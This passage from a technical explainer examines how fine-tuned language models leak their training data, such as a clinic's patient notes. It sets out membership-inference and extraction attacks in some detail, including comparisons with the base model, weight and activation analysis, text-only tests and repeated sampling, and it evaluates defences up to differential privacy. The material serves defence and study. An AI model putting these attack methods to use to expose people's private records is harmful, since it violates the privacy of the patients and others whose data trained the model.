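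The comparison also leaves out an attack that was possible before any deletion, which is to steer the old model away from the public base. The table compares using both releases with using the old model alone, so it does not show how much the second release adds for an attacker who has the public base. The new model should be a better reference than the base because it has learned the clinic's style, but the extra harm may be smaller than the difference in the table.

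Collecting several deletion requests before retraining would probably not help much, because the proportion of data removed had only a minor effect on extraction in tests on Phi-1.5. The number of passes the old model had made over the data mattered more. With more passes, the old model memorised more, and comparing it with the retrained model added less to extraction.

Refusing to delete would not protect the patient either, because the old model would keep leaking to everyone who can use it. The clinic would do better to limit who can copy any version, so that a later deletion protects the patient from more people. If it has already published the weights, it can still protect the patient from new users, but not from people who kept the old copies.

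### The case for a closed base

The strongest way to deny attackers the right reference is to fine-tune a model whose weights only the provider has. When window voting had no reference model instead of the true base, its detection rate fell from 14.6% to 1.8%, barely better than flagging texts at random. Ilić and colleagues state that their learned classifier cannot attack closed services. Withholding the base model therefore substantially benefits an organisation whose main worry is strangers testing its model.

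How much protection withholding the base model gives depends on what the provider lets outsiders query. The classifier needs answers from the fine-tuned model and its base, but not their weights, so an attacker could compare the two if a provider returned full scores for both its standard model and the customer's version. Ran and colleagues noted in 2025 that major commercial services did not return the information such attacks need. In that case, much of the protection comes from limits on what the service returns, and a developer can impose the same limits on a model with a public base.

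The drawback is that the organisation must send its training records to the provider, which then has no need to infer anything about them. The provider also receives doctors' later queries to the tool.

*Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations and Outperform their Closed Alternatives* (Hanke et al., 2024) examined four methods meant to adapt closed models without revealing private data. All four exposed users' queries to the provider. Three also exposed a large share of the training data, and the fourth avoided this only by using an open model on the organisation's own machines. The methods also performed worse and cost more than privately tuning an open model locally. The cost and quality comparisons may have changed since 2024, as both kinds of model have improved. Query exposure is harder to change, because a provider's model ordinarily has to process a query to answer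 it.

Closed models are also harder to protect by other means and harder to check. Marek and colleagues excluded them from their benchmark partly because the services did not allow training with differential privacy. The services also withheld the detailed probabilities needed to measure leakage. The restrictions that hinder an attacker therefore also stop customers from measuring how much their own models leak.

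A closed base model makes most sense for an organisation whose records the provider already stores, such as a company that keeps its customer emails in the provider's cloud. Fine-tuning there discloses little more to the provider, and outsiders lose their best reference for comparison. The clinic, however, chose a local model to keep patient notes on its own machines, and a closed base would mean sending them all to another company.

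## Restricting what users can see of the fine-tuned model

The clinic can keep its public base model and limit what outsiders get from the fine-tuned one. It could publish the weights, return a log-probability for any text a user submits, return scores for only the few most likely next tokens, or return only text. Researchers' labels for these levels can be misleading. Wang and colleagues call an attack "black-box" if it needs only samples from the model and its loss on chosen texts, but a tool that returns only drafted letters doesn't reveal that loss.

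### What the weights reveal without any candidate text

Publishing the weights makes every other restriction pointless, because anyone who downloads them can compute any probability on their own machine, with no rate limit or log. An attacker can also subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and study the difference, even without any notes to test.

One way to do this uses gradients. A training step on a text x moves the weights in the direction that lowers x's loss fastest, which is minus the gradient, −∇ℓ(x). If v is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, then

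alignment(x) = −∇ℓ(x) · v / |v|

measures how far a step on x would move the model in the direction that fine-tuning took it. Suppose a model has only two weights and fine-tuning changed them by (3, 4), a distance of 5. A text whose training step is (0.6, 0.8) has an alignment of (1.8 + 3.2) / 5 = 1, the most that a step of that length can have. A text whose step is (0.8, −0.6) has an alignment of 0.

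Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, used this measure to estimate what share of a model's fine-tuning data came from each category of text. They scored 2,500 sample texts of known categories at 15 points between the base model's weights and the fine-tuned model's. A small network trained on models with known mixtures then converted the scores into shares. For models fine-tuned on 5,000 texts, the average error in a category's share was 4.6 percentage points for BERT, an early Google model, and 10.4 for GPT-2. Guessing equal shares gave an average error of 15.4 points, so the error for GPT-2 was only about a third lower than that of a guess. The attacker also needs labelled samples from the same source as the training data. For a model trained on one hospital's notes, an outsider would have to use notes from another hospital, and the estimates would probably be worse.

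*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for public documents that could stand in for the private ones. The researchers selected 1,000 Wikipedia passages whose combined gradients pointed most nearly from the base model's weights to the fine-tuned model's, then trained a new model on them. When the task was sorting news into four topics, the new model was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 65.6% for training on randomly chosen passages and 88.3% for training on the real data.

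The substitute documents had much of the training value of the real ones but little of their content. In a second experiment, on a Llama model fine-tuned on web pages, the substitutes were almost as far in meaning from the real documents as random documents were (1.329 against 1.331 on the team's distance measure). A rival could use this method to copy what the clinic's model can do, but not to read a patient's note.

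A third method compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a base model and a fine-tuned one and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. They then added this average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, one model that had learned false facts about baking produced instructions for a cake.

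An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and it did over 30 times better on specific details. The 33 models in the study had all learned something narrow and unusual, so their traces may be stronger than those of an ordinary fine-tuned model. Minder and colleagues think the trace comes from whatever all the training examples have in common. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed it, but the model then sometimes learned its intended task less well.

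The shared subject can itself be sensitive. If the clinic had trained only on notes from its addiction service, an activation comparison might reveal this to someone without inside knowledge, who would then know what a positive membership result implies about a patient.

Users who have the weights can also run membership tests that use gradients. Wang and colleagues' gradient-based classifier detected 22% of members in the pretraining data of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at a 0.5% false positive rate, while a test using only the model's loss detected 0.25%. They trained the classifier on 10,000 known members, which an outsider is unlikely to have for a private dataset.

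### Scores for generated text and scores for supplied text

To compare the fine-tuned model with its base, an attacker needs the probability each model assigns to every token in a text the attacker already has. Many services return probabilities only for tokens the model generates. If the clinic's tool writes "broke a wrist on the stairs" and reports a probability of 0.5 for "stairs", an attacker who holds the ferry sentence learns only that "ferry" had a probability of at most 0.5.

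A list of the most likely tokens reveals more. If "ferry" had a probability of 0.3, it would appear in a list of the top five. An attacker could submit successively longer openings of the same note and collect a score for every token that appears in the list, using one query per token. If the list contains only the model's first choice, the attacker gets no score wherever the note differs from that choice, and the error-position score depends on those positions. Short lists are still a weak barrier, because earlier researchers recovered hidden probabilities from restricted interfaces.

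In mid-2025, Li, Wu and colleagues checked 14 companies that sell access to language models. Thirteen documented support for returning token scores, and eight returned them in practice, including OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and Together AI. This supports the team's claim that their extraction attack is realistic, because the attack uses scores for the model's own output. The survey doesn't show that any of the eight would score a text supplied by the user, so it provides little evidence about the comparison with the base model.

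Such surveys also go out of date quickly. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, December 2025) lists Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the services that expose log-probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic among those that return only text. In the earlier survey, OpenAI returned scores while Google and Grok did not. The services may have changed between the two surveys, or their policies may vary by model. An organisation that rents hosting for its fine-tuned model would have to test what its service returns.

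The clinic runs its model itself, so its serving software matters more than any vendor's policy. Chen and colleagues point out that the prompt_logprobs option in vLLM, a common open-source program for running language models, returns the scores their attack needs. The clinic can protect these scores while using vLLM if its drafting tool does not let users turn that option on or reach the server directly.

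### How many attempts text-only extraction takes

If the tool returns only text, an attacker can still recover a record by asking often enough. Where the true continuation has probability p, the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The table applies this formula and adds how long the attempts would take if the clinic allowed each user 100 requests a day.

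| Probability of the true continuation | Samples needed | Time at 100 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | Less than a day |
| 0.1 | 29 | Less than a day |
| 0.01 | 299 | 3 days |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 30 days |
| 0.000001 | About 3 million | 82 years |

In the last row, a million samples would give a 63% chance. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) proposed describing extraction by the number of queries needed to make success likely, because a single attempt can miss text that a user who samples repeatedly would get.

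Text-only access does little to protect records the model has memorised strongly. When given eight tokens, Wang and colleagues' three-pass models assigned most true continuations a probability above 0.1. Twenty-nine requests would usually be enough to produce any given one of these continuations, and a doctor might make that many in a normal day.

Restricting what users can see protects weakly memorised text much more. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how much of *The Da Vinci Code* Llama 3.1 70B had memorised during pretraining. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any comparable passage from a later novel by the same author that the model could not have seen. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% would be likely to come out word for word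 within 100,000 attempts. An attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to extract a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, which would take about 95 billion years at a thousand attempts per second.

Cooper and colleagues mention a search method that extracts some low-probability passages with about as much compute as generating 20 samples. The method needs token scores as it runs, so a tool that returns only text would block it.

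### Membership tests that need only text

Hiding whether a record was in the fine-tuning data is harder than hiding the record's text. To test for membership, He et al. estimate each token's probability from how close in meaning it is to the token the model generates in its place. If a note reads "patient reports chest tightness" and the model continues "chest" with "pain", the estimate for "tightness" is fairly high because the two words are related. It would be lower if the model had generated "X-ray". The attacker can use any public model to learn how to convert similarity into probability, so concealing which base model the clinic used would not stop this test.

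Besides their pretraining experiments, they attacked two fine-tuned models that other developers had published. On a medical chat model based on Llama 3.2 3B, the text-only test had an AUC of 0.87 and detected 20.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate. A test that used the model's true loss had an AUC of 0.86 and detected 19.2%. On a smaller model fine-tuned on history questions, the text-only test detected 8.9% and the loss test 7.8%. Hiding the probabilities therefore gave almost no protection against the simplest test. Subtracting the base model's score usually makes a loss test more accurate, but neither test did this, so these results don't show how a text-only attack compares with the best attacks that use the base model.

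An employer with a copy of one note would still get strong evidence from a positive result on the text-only test. If the employer starts with a 50% suspicion, a positive result on the medical chat model raises it to 95%, compared with 98% for the error-position score on Llama-2 and AG News. The tests differ more in how many members they detect. The text-only test misses about four in five, while the error-position score misses about half. These results come from different models, so comparing them gives only a rough guide to what hiding the probabilities would achieve.

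Lu and colleagues instead start from the observation that a model has little left to learn about a text it has already trained on. They place a related passage before the candidate text and measure how much the passage helps the model predict that text. A small improvement suggests membership. In the text-only version, they replace true probabilities with similarity scores like those of He and colleagues. The table shows AUCs for a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B model when the attacker sees only text.

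| Fine-tuning data | He and colleagues' test | Lu and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' questions to doctors | 0.735 | 0.914 |
| Medical instructions | 0.776 | 0.781 |
| News articles and summaries | 0.902 | 0.935 |

These averages may overstate the danger to a particular patient. Lu and colleagues report no text-only detection rates at a low false positive rate, but when they used true probabilities on the same patients' questions, one version of their test detected only 5.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate, despite an AUC of 0.898.

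Other tests rely on repeated sampling. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) has the model continue the opening of a text many times and counts how many short word sequences from the real ending appear in the output. This test was at least as accurate as tests with access to the model's internals, and its accuracy improved with more samples. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) applies text-only testing to people and organisations instead of single texts. This matters because an employer is more likely to know an employee's name than to have a copy of their medical notes.

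These results show that a text-only service is still open to weaker tests, one of which worked as well on the medical chat model as reading the loss directly. Ilić and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that "closed APIs remain unaffected" by their learned classifier. That is correct for the classifier, which needs scores that a text-only service doesn't supply, but it doesn't cover the weaker tests. Returning only text makes the probabilities harder to learn but doesn't change them. Changing them takes a different kind of defence, such as combining several models.

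### Rate limits, vetting and logs

A rate limit protects against mass screening far better than against a test of one targeted note. The test by He and colleagues takes one request per token, so a 300-token note takes 300 requests, or three days at a limit of 100 a day. Testing 40,000 notes of that length would take 12 million requests and more than 300 years. Ten accounts would cut this to about 33 years, so the protection depends on how well the clinic controls who can open an account.

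An attack can also work with fewer requests, though less accurately. When He and colleagues queried only the last quarter of each text's tokens, AUC on one set of pretraining data fell from 0.67 to 0.63, and detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 14.4% to 10.0%. They suggest limiting prompt length, because the tests work better on longer texts. The clinic's tool has to accept whole patient notes, so it could not set a very short limit.

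None of these experiments measured how well customer vetting or logging works, so the argument for them is based on what the attacks require. Vetting reduces every harm by reducing the number of possible attackers. It would work best against strangers and worst against a curious employee at an outside practice with a legitimate account. An insurer or employer could also ask such an employee to run a test for them.

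Logs help the clinic detect attacks that look different from normal work. Three hundred requests that each extend the same note by one token, or thousands with the same opening, are easy to spot, but five requests that recover a strongly memorised record are not. Logs also let the clinic find out afterwards which patients an attacker asked about. But they contain any notes the doctors pasted in, so the clinic would have another collection of private text to protect.

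### Filters on copied text

A filter compares each draft with the training records before the user sees it and blocks copied passages. It addresses extraction directly, including for the strongly memorised records that rate limits fail to protect. But a filter that looks only for exact copies will miss copies with small changes. In Cooper and colleagues' experiment, an attacker could reach 12.3% of the book within 100,000 attempts when only exact copies counted, and at least 18.7% when each 50-token passage could contain up to five token changes. A filter that blocked only exact 50-token matches would therefore have missed about a third of the reachable text.

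The clinic could block shorter matches. Five changes divide a 50-token passage into at most six unbroken pieces, which together keep at least 45 of the original tokens, so at least one piece has eight or more. A filter that blocks every eight-token match would therefore catch all these near-copies. It would also block standard advice about medication and follow-up, which appears in many notes. It could also block a letter a doctor requests about a patient whose earlier notes were in the training data, because the letter may need to repeat the same history.

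Filters on copied passages don't stop text-only membership tests. The test by He and colleagues uses only one generated token per request, so no output is long enough for a filter to match. A filter can even make membership easier to infer, because if the tool refuses to show a passage that matches a training record, the user can learn from the refusal that the passage was in the training data. The clinic could have the tool silently write another draft, but a user who repeatedly fails to get an obvious continuation might still work out why.

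## Fine-tuning choices that reduce leakage without a guarantee

Access limits and filters don't change the fine-tuned model's probabilities. The clinic can also train the model so that those probabilities reveal less about the notes. Most ways of doing this are choices developers already make to reduce cost or improve accuracy.

These options are easy to overrate because a model can leak less simply by learning less from the fine-tuning data. Lower leakage is only worthwhile if the model stays useful. Researchers often measure usefulness by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on held-out text. A perplexity of 3.5 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 3.5 equally likely tokens.

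### LoRA instead of full fine-tuning

LoRA changes the base model's weights only by adding products of narrow matrices, which leaves less room for the details of particular records. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models on XSum news articles with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, then used their error-position score to measure detection rates at a 1% false positive rate.

| Model | Full, detected | LoRA, detected | Full, AUC | LoRA, AUC |
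|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% | 0.993 | 0.553 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% | 0.998 | 0.835 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% | 0.999 | 0.840 |

LoRA cut detection 55-fold on the smallest model but only about sixfold on the largest. If an employer starts with a 50% suspicion, a positive result raises it to just 60% on the LoRA version of GPT-2, but to 95% on the LoRA version of Llama-2. Positive results on Llama-2 are therefore rarer with LoRA but almost as convincing as without it.

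Ran and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of only 4 and still reached AUCs of 0.721 to 0.775 on Llama-2, with the base model as reference. Their best AUC on GPT-2 XL was 0.603, and their Llama-2 figures are below the 0.840 in the table, so their results don't contradict the 1.5% figure.

Several things besides the method affect the result:

- **Model size.** At a fixed rank, a larger model gets more trainable numbers, because its matrices are wider and it has more of them. When Ran and colleagues adjusted the rank to keep that number roughly constant, leakage rose with size up to about a billion parameters and then fell.
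- **Data.** With the same LoRA settings on Llama-2, the error-position score detected about five times as many members on AG News as on WikiText.
- **Attack.** On that AG News model, the plain loss difference had an AUC of 0.844 and the error-position score 0.961.

Rank also affects leakage, and Chen and colleagues measured both the effect and its downside. They fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on educational texts and attacked it with window voting, again using the base model as the reference.

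| Training | Share of weights trained | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 0.837 | 14.6% | 3.49 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.75% | 0.748 | 7.4% | 3.77 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.38% | 0.698 | 4.8% | 3.82 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.19% | 0.634 | 2.9% | 3.88 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.09% | 0.578 | 1.8% | 3.93 |

Each reduction in LoRA rank left fewer records exposed but made the model worse at predicting text. Full fine-tuning lowered the loss on held-out texts by 0.331 per token, which implies a perplexity of about 4.86 for the base model before fine-tuning. If the table's perplexities refer to the same texts, rank 64 kept about 77% of that improvement and rank 8 about 64%. Leakage fell much faster than usefulness, which is an argument for LoRA.

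A fair comparison would use a fully fine-tuned model stopped at the same perplexity. Chen and colleagues cite recent work that found LoRA is not a robust defence once usefulness is matched in this way. The same doubt applies to the 55-fold reduction, because Ilić and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods. Developers usually use a higher rate for LoRA, so the small LoRA model may have learned less about the articles.

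LoRA also reduces copying of training text. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found almost none in GPT-2 and Llama 3 models fine-tuned with LoRA, which still performed well on their tasks. But even if a model never reproduces a private note, the probability it assigns to the note may still reveal that the note was in the training data.

### Which layers to train, and dropout

A developer using LoRA also chooses which matrices to adapt. Ran and colleagues left out the "up" and "gate" matrices, which widen the signal inside each layer of Llama-2, and raised the rank elsewhere to keep the number of trained parameters similar. The best AUC fell from 0.765 to 0.620 on news and from 0.775 to 0.654 on medical exam questions. Performance barely dropped on news but dropped moderately on the medical questions, possibly because those matrices store factual knowledge.

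Dropout switches off a random share of the network at each training step, so that the model cannot rely on any one part of it. Raising the share from 5% to 95% lowered the best AUC on news from 0.765 to 0.610 and left the held-out loss at 1.098. On medical questions, the AUC fell from 0.775 to 0.691 and the loss rose slightly, from 0.950 to 0.959. Of the measures that reduced leakage in the study, dropout raised the held-out loss the least. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, affected neither the AUC nor the loss. The 4-bit version of QLoRA lowered the AUC by only 0.024 to 0.030.

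Ran and colleagues assume an attacker who has both the adapter and the base model. Comparing the two usually remained the strongest attack under these defences. However, their fifteen tests predate the error-position score and window voting, and the researchers report AUC rather than detection at a low false positive rate. It is unknown how much of dropout's benefit would remain under the newer attacks.

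### Fewer passes and more records

With fewer passes over the data, each record directly updates the model fewer times. On the fully fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, detection was already 54.1% after one pass and rose to 90.2% after three. Stopping before the model overfits doesn't help much. In their main experiments, Ilić and colleagues kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out text, and the 99.0% for Llama-2 comes from a model chosen this way.

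Jun and No report a case where one pass did protect the data. On LLaDA, the model that fills in blanks, their test detected 1.3% of members after one pass, 9.4% after two, and 46.6% when they kept the best version from up to four passes. The records were safe after one pass mainly because the model had barely learned anything. Relative to the base, its loss on held-out text fell by 0.002 after one pass, 0.027 after two, and 0.100 in the selected version, so one pass gave only 2% of the eventual improvement.

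A larger dataset weakens each record's influence and usually improves the model. For the small Qwen model mentioned earlier, each fivefold increase, from 10,000 texts to 50,000 and then to 250,000, lowered the attack's AUC by 0.073, to a final value of 0.724. Three points are too few to show that this trend would continue, but if it did, the attack would be no better than guessing at around 35 million texts, far more than the clinic's 2,000 notes.

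### Removing duplicates, names and identifiers

Removing duplicates limits each record to the exposures the developer intended. Detection rose steeply with repeated exposure in the OLMo experiment, so the clinic might reduce leakage considerably by deleting passages that doctors copied forward. But the remaining copy still influences the model. Tran, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *Tokens for Learning, Tokens for Unlearning*, summarise earlier work as showing that deduplication lowers the risk of membership inference but does not eliminate it.

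Some repetition is also hard to remove. In *CTIGuardian*, Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B for 14 passes on reports about cyberattacks and recovered 12% to 22% of the sensitive items, depending on the type. Port numbers and software versions leaked more than email addresses, which the team attributes to repetition. Port 80, for example, appears in many reports, and deleting those mentions would make the model less useful. A clinic would have the same difficulty with common drugs and doses. However, a model can guess port 80 without having memorised any report, so the match count probably overstates the leak.

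Removing names and identifiers limits what an attacker can read, but the attacker can still test whether a note was in the fine-tuning data. If 15 tokens of a 300-token note identify the patient, the other 285 still carry the membership signal. Tran and colleagues make this point about identifier removal in general. An attacker who knows about the scrubbing can run similar software on the candidate note before testing it. Automatic tools also miss identifiers in disguised or unusual formats, as Batan Arachchige and colleagues note. Scrubbing is still worth doing, because a recovered note does less harm without a name, and a letter-drafting model can take the name from the doctor's request.

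### Losses that skip or reverse some tokens

Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the training loss, so the model is never directly trained to predict them. A fixed rule based on the preceding tokens determines which to skip, so the same tokens are skipped each time a passage repeats. If the rule skips one token in four, a 50-token passage has about 12 untrained tokens, and a model that guesses each correctly half the time will reproduce the whole passage about once in 4,000 attempts.

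Goldfish loss works well against copying. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model that saw passages 128 times in pretraining reproduced most of them with an overlap score above 0.95 out of 1. With Goldfish loss, the score stayed below 0.4, and results on general benchmarks were as good or better. *Democratizing AI* (2025) applied the method to the continued training of models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, and exact copying fell to about the same level as for text not used in that training. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that adding LoRA to Goldfish loss reduced copying further, especially when the data contained duplicates.

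The rule does almost nothing against membership inference, because the attacker can still use the tokens that were not skipped. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 3,000 Wikipedia texts and compared each with a separate reference model. The table gives the attack's AUC, with the fine-tuned model's perplexity in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary training | Goldfish loss | Dual-purpose loss |
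|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.967 (12.73) | 0.954 (12.85) | 0.463 (13.63) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.985 (6.44) | 0.981 (6.47) | 0.485 (6.55) |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.936 (3.83) | 0.929 (3.84) | 0.440 (4.01) |

Goldfish loss lowered AUC only from 0.911 to 0.886 when the attacker instead used the model that fine-tuning started from, which in this case had been prepared so that it would leak. An attacker who knew the skipping rule could do even better by scoring only the trained tokens.

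The dual-purpose loss in the last column is Tran and colleagues' own method. During training, it compares the model with a reference model trained on set-aside records to find memorised tokens. It then trains the model to unlearn those tokens and to learn the ones it predicts poorly. Perplexity rose by 2% to 7%, and the attack seemed to fail completely.

But an AUC of 0.440 still reveals some membership information, because members now score slightly lower than non-members. An attacker who knows about the defence can reverse the score and get an AUC of 0.560. This attack is weak, but it is also the crudest one available. The study's four tests use average losses or the best-predicted tokens, and none checks for tokens that training has made less likely. A classifier trained on other models with the same defence might learn to find them.

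### Paraphrasing the most exposed records

*SOFT* (2025) proposes using loss to find the records that a model learns most strongly, then training on paraphrases of them. Chen and colleagues tested this against window voting with the true base model as the reference. Of the options here, it gave the best trade-off between leakage and perplexity. AUC fell from 0.837 to 0.494 and detection fell from 14.6% to 1.2%, while perplexity was practically unchanged at 3.48.

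However, the attacker in that test looked only for the original wording. An attacker who knew about the defence could paraphrase the candidate several ways and test every version. The paraphrase used for training also still describes the same patient, so the model may have learned the facts even when the attacker correctly concludes that it wasn't trained on the original sentence. In medical notes, paraphrasing can also change a dose or drop a "not", and perplexity would barely change as a result of such errors.

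### Altering the probabilities a service returns

To defend against their own extraction attack, Li, Wu and colleagues leave training unchanged and change the model's token scores when it answers. If the attacker looks for positions where the top token's probability is below a threshold τ, the provider picks a random number between τ and 1 and raises the top token's score until its probability equals that number. With a threshold of 0.8, the probability of "stairs" might rise from 0.5 to 0.9, which would lower that of "ferry" from 0.3 to 0.06.

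The defence reduced accuracy only slightly on a coding benchmark. But the paper gives no extraction rate with the defence switched on, so the case for protection depends on the argument that an attacker can no longer find the attack's branching points. It also reports no test against membership attacks that use the base model. The rewriting lowers the probability of every token except the first by the same factor, so the ratios between those lowered probabilities stay the same, and an attacker who sees several of them could compare their ratios with the base model's. Someone with the weights can skip the defence.

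### Why a measured reduction is not a promise

All these results measure particular attacks, and stronger attacks can soon supersede them, as happened with LoRA. Wen and colleagues concluded in 2023 that LoRA fine-tuning was not vulnerable to membership inference. Ran and colleagues, who point out that that study used only one attack, reached an AUC of 0.775 in 2025 with a larger set of tests. In January 2026, the error-position score detected 46.7% of members in a LoRA-tuned Llama-2 at a 1% false positive rate, while the plain loss test detected 1.6%. A developer who had audited that model with the loss test would have seen almost nothing above the 1% expected from random flagging. The loss test also did much worse on LLaDA, where its AUC was 0.527, compared with 0.902 for Jun and No's attack.

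Older attacks therefore give a lower limit on leakage, and the true figure may be much higher. A developer can repeat the audit whenever a better attack appears, but if the weights are already public, it is too late to act on a bad result.

A second problem is that good overall metrics can hide the leakage of rare records, as *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) argues. Suppose an attack identifies 20 of the clinic's 2,000 notes with certainty and can only guess about the rest. Its AUC would be 0.505, and it would detect 2% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The clinic would probably approve this model, even though 20 patients, most likely those with the most unusual histories, would have no protection.

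## Differential privacy: a limit that holds whatever the attacker compares against

A measured reduction in leakage applies only to the attacks someone has tried. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. It adds randomness to training, so the clinic would have been almost as likely to get the same model if any one note had been missing.

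### The definition

Let M be a training procedure, including its random choices, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is differentially private with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) if, for every such pair and every set S of models that training could produce,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Suppose S contains every model that gives the sentence about the ferry to Mull an unusually high probability, and training without that patient's note produces such a model 10% of the time. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, training with the note can produce one at most 27% of the time. If ε is 0.1, the limit is 11%.

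The δ term allows for rare failures, which can be serious. A procedure that published each note in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition even with ε at zero. With 2,000 notes and a δ of 0.00001, it would have a 2% chance of publishing at least one. Developers therefore set δ far below one divided by the number of records.

### How DP-SGD works

The standard way to train a model under this definition is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Each training step goes as follows:

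1. The program draws a random batch, including each note with the same small probability.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each note in the batch. Ordinary training needs only their average.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient is longer than a limit C, the program shrinks it to length C and keeps its direction.
4. It adds the clipped gradients together and adds random noise to every coordinate of the sum. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
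5. It divides the result by the expected batch size and updates the weights.

With a limit of C = 0.1, a gradient of (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, becomes (0.06, 0.08). An unusual note that would have changed the weights a lot now has no more influence than any other note at the limit. Adding or removing one note changes the sum by at most C, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect.

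Every step still leaks a little, and privacy accounting tracks the total. Adding up the ε of each step gives a valid limit, but one much higher than necessary. Better methods give a lower limit by taking into account that any given note is missing from most batches and that an attacker doesn't know which ones.

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used DP-SGD to pretrain a 1-billion-parameter Google model from scratch. They made 100,000 updates with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and about 518,000 sequences per batch. If the batches came from the whole 13-trillion-token dataset, each sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of appearing in a given batch. The total ε was only 2, although a single step on a batch certain to contain a given sequence would have been much less private.

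### Why a public base does not weaken the guarantee

The clinic starts training from the same public base whether or not a particular patient's note is in the data. The base is therefore a fixed part of M and is the same on both sides of the inequality, so the definition already allows for an attacker who knows it.

The inequality also covers any attack that compares the fine-tuned model with the base. Suppose an attacker computes log p_target(x) − log p_base(x) and flags the note when the difference exceeds a threshold. The possible fine-tuned models that would lead the attacker to flag the note form a set S, and the inequality holds for every S. The same argument applies to window voting, a learned classifier or a comparison of weights.

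The inequality also holds for every dataset D, so it covers an attacker who already has the clinic's other 1,999 notes and can train an ideal reference model. It still holds if a dishonest supplier has prepared the base model for extraction, or if other people have contributed poisoned examples to the training data. For the guarantee to apply, the clinic must do the clipping and add the noise itself, and keep the random numbers secret.

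The outcome in the definition is the entire fine-tuned model, so the clinic can publish the weights without weakening the guarantee. The guarantee doesn't depend on rate limits or hidden probabilities, although they may still reduce the leakage that a large ε permits.

Further releases add to the total ε. If the clinic trains models in January and July with an ε of 1 each, a note used in both has a combined ε of at most 2. If the clinic instead retrains without a patient's note, comparing the old and new models can reveal no more about the note than the January guarantee allowed. If the clinic trains 20 versions with different settings on the private notes and publishes the best, it must also account for that choice, because the choice depends on the notes.

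### The limit on detection

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be the set of models that would make the attacker flag note x. Training with x produces a model in S with a probability equal to the true positive rate (TPR), and training without x does so with a probability equal to the false positive rate (FPR). Substituting these into the definition gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

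At a 0.1% false positive rate and a negligible δ, an ε of 1 therefore allows an attack to detect at most 0.27% of members. At an ε of 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the formula allows 298%, which is no limit at all. A second inequality comes from swapping the two datasets and considering the models that do not lead to a flag:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ

It lowers the limit at an ε of 8 only to 99.97%.

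The first inequality also means that, when δ is negligible, a positive result can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε. The last column of the table applies this limit to an employer who initially puts the probability of membership at 50%.

| ε | Most members detected at 0.1% false positives | Most members detected at 1% false positives | Highest belief after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
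| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 7.4% | 88% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 55% | 98% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

Together, the two inequalities also cap the AUC at e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This cap is the same number as the employer's highest belief, and it equals 0.525 when ε is 0.1 and 0.73 when ε is 1.

These limits describe the worst case, and an actual attack may be much less successful. A developer who trains with an ε of 8 has almost no formal guarantee and has to rely on measurements again.

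### What attacks achieve against private models

Marek and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model in four ways, including full fine-tuning and LoRA. The table shows average AUCs for attacks that used either the base model or a shadow model as the reference.

| Fine-tuning text | Reference | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the pretraining data (chat dialogues, German Wikipedia) | Base | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
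| Unlike the pretraining data | Shadow model | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Like the pretraining data (books, code, emails) | Base | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Like the pretraining data | Shadow model | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

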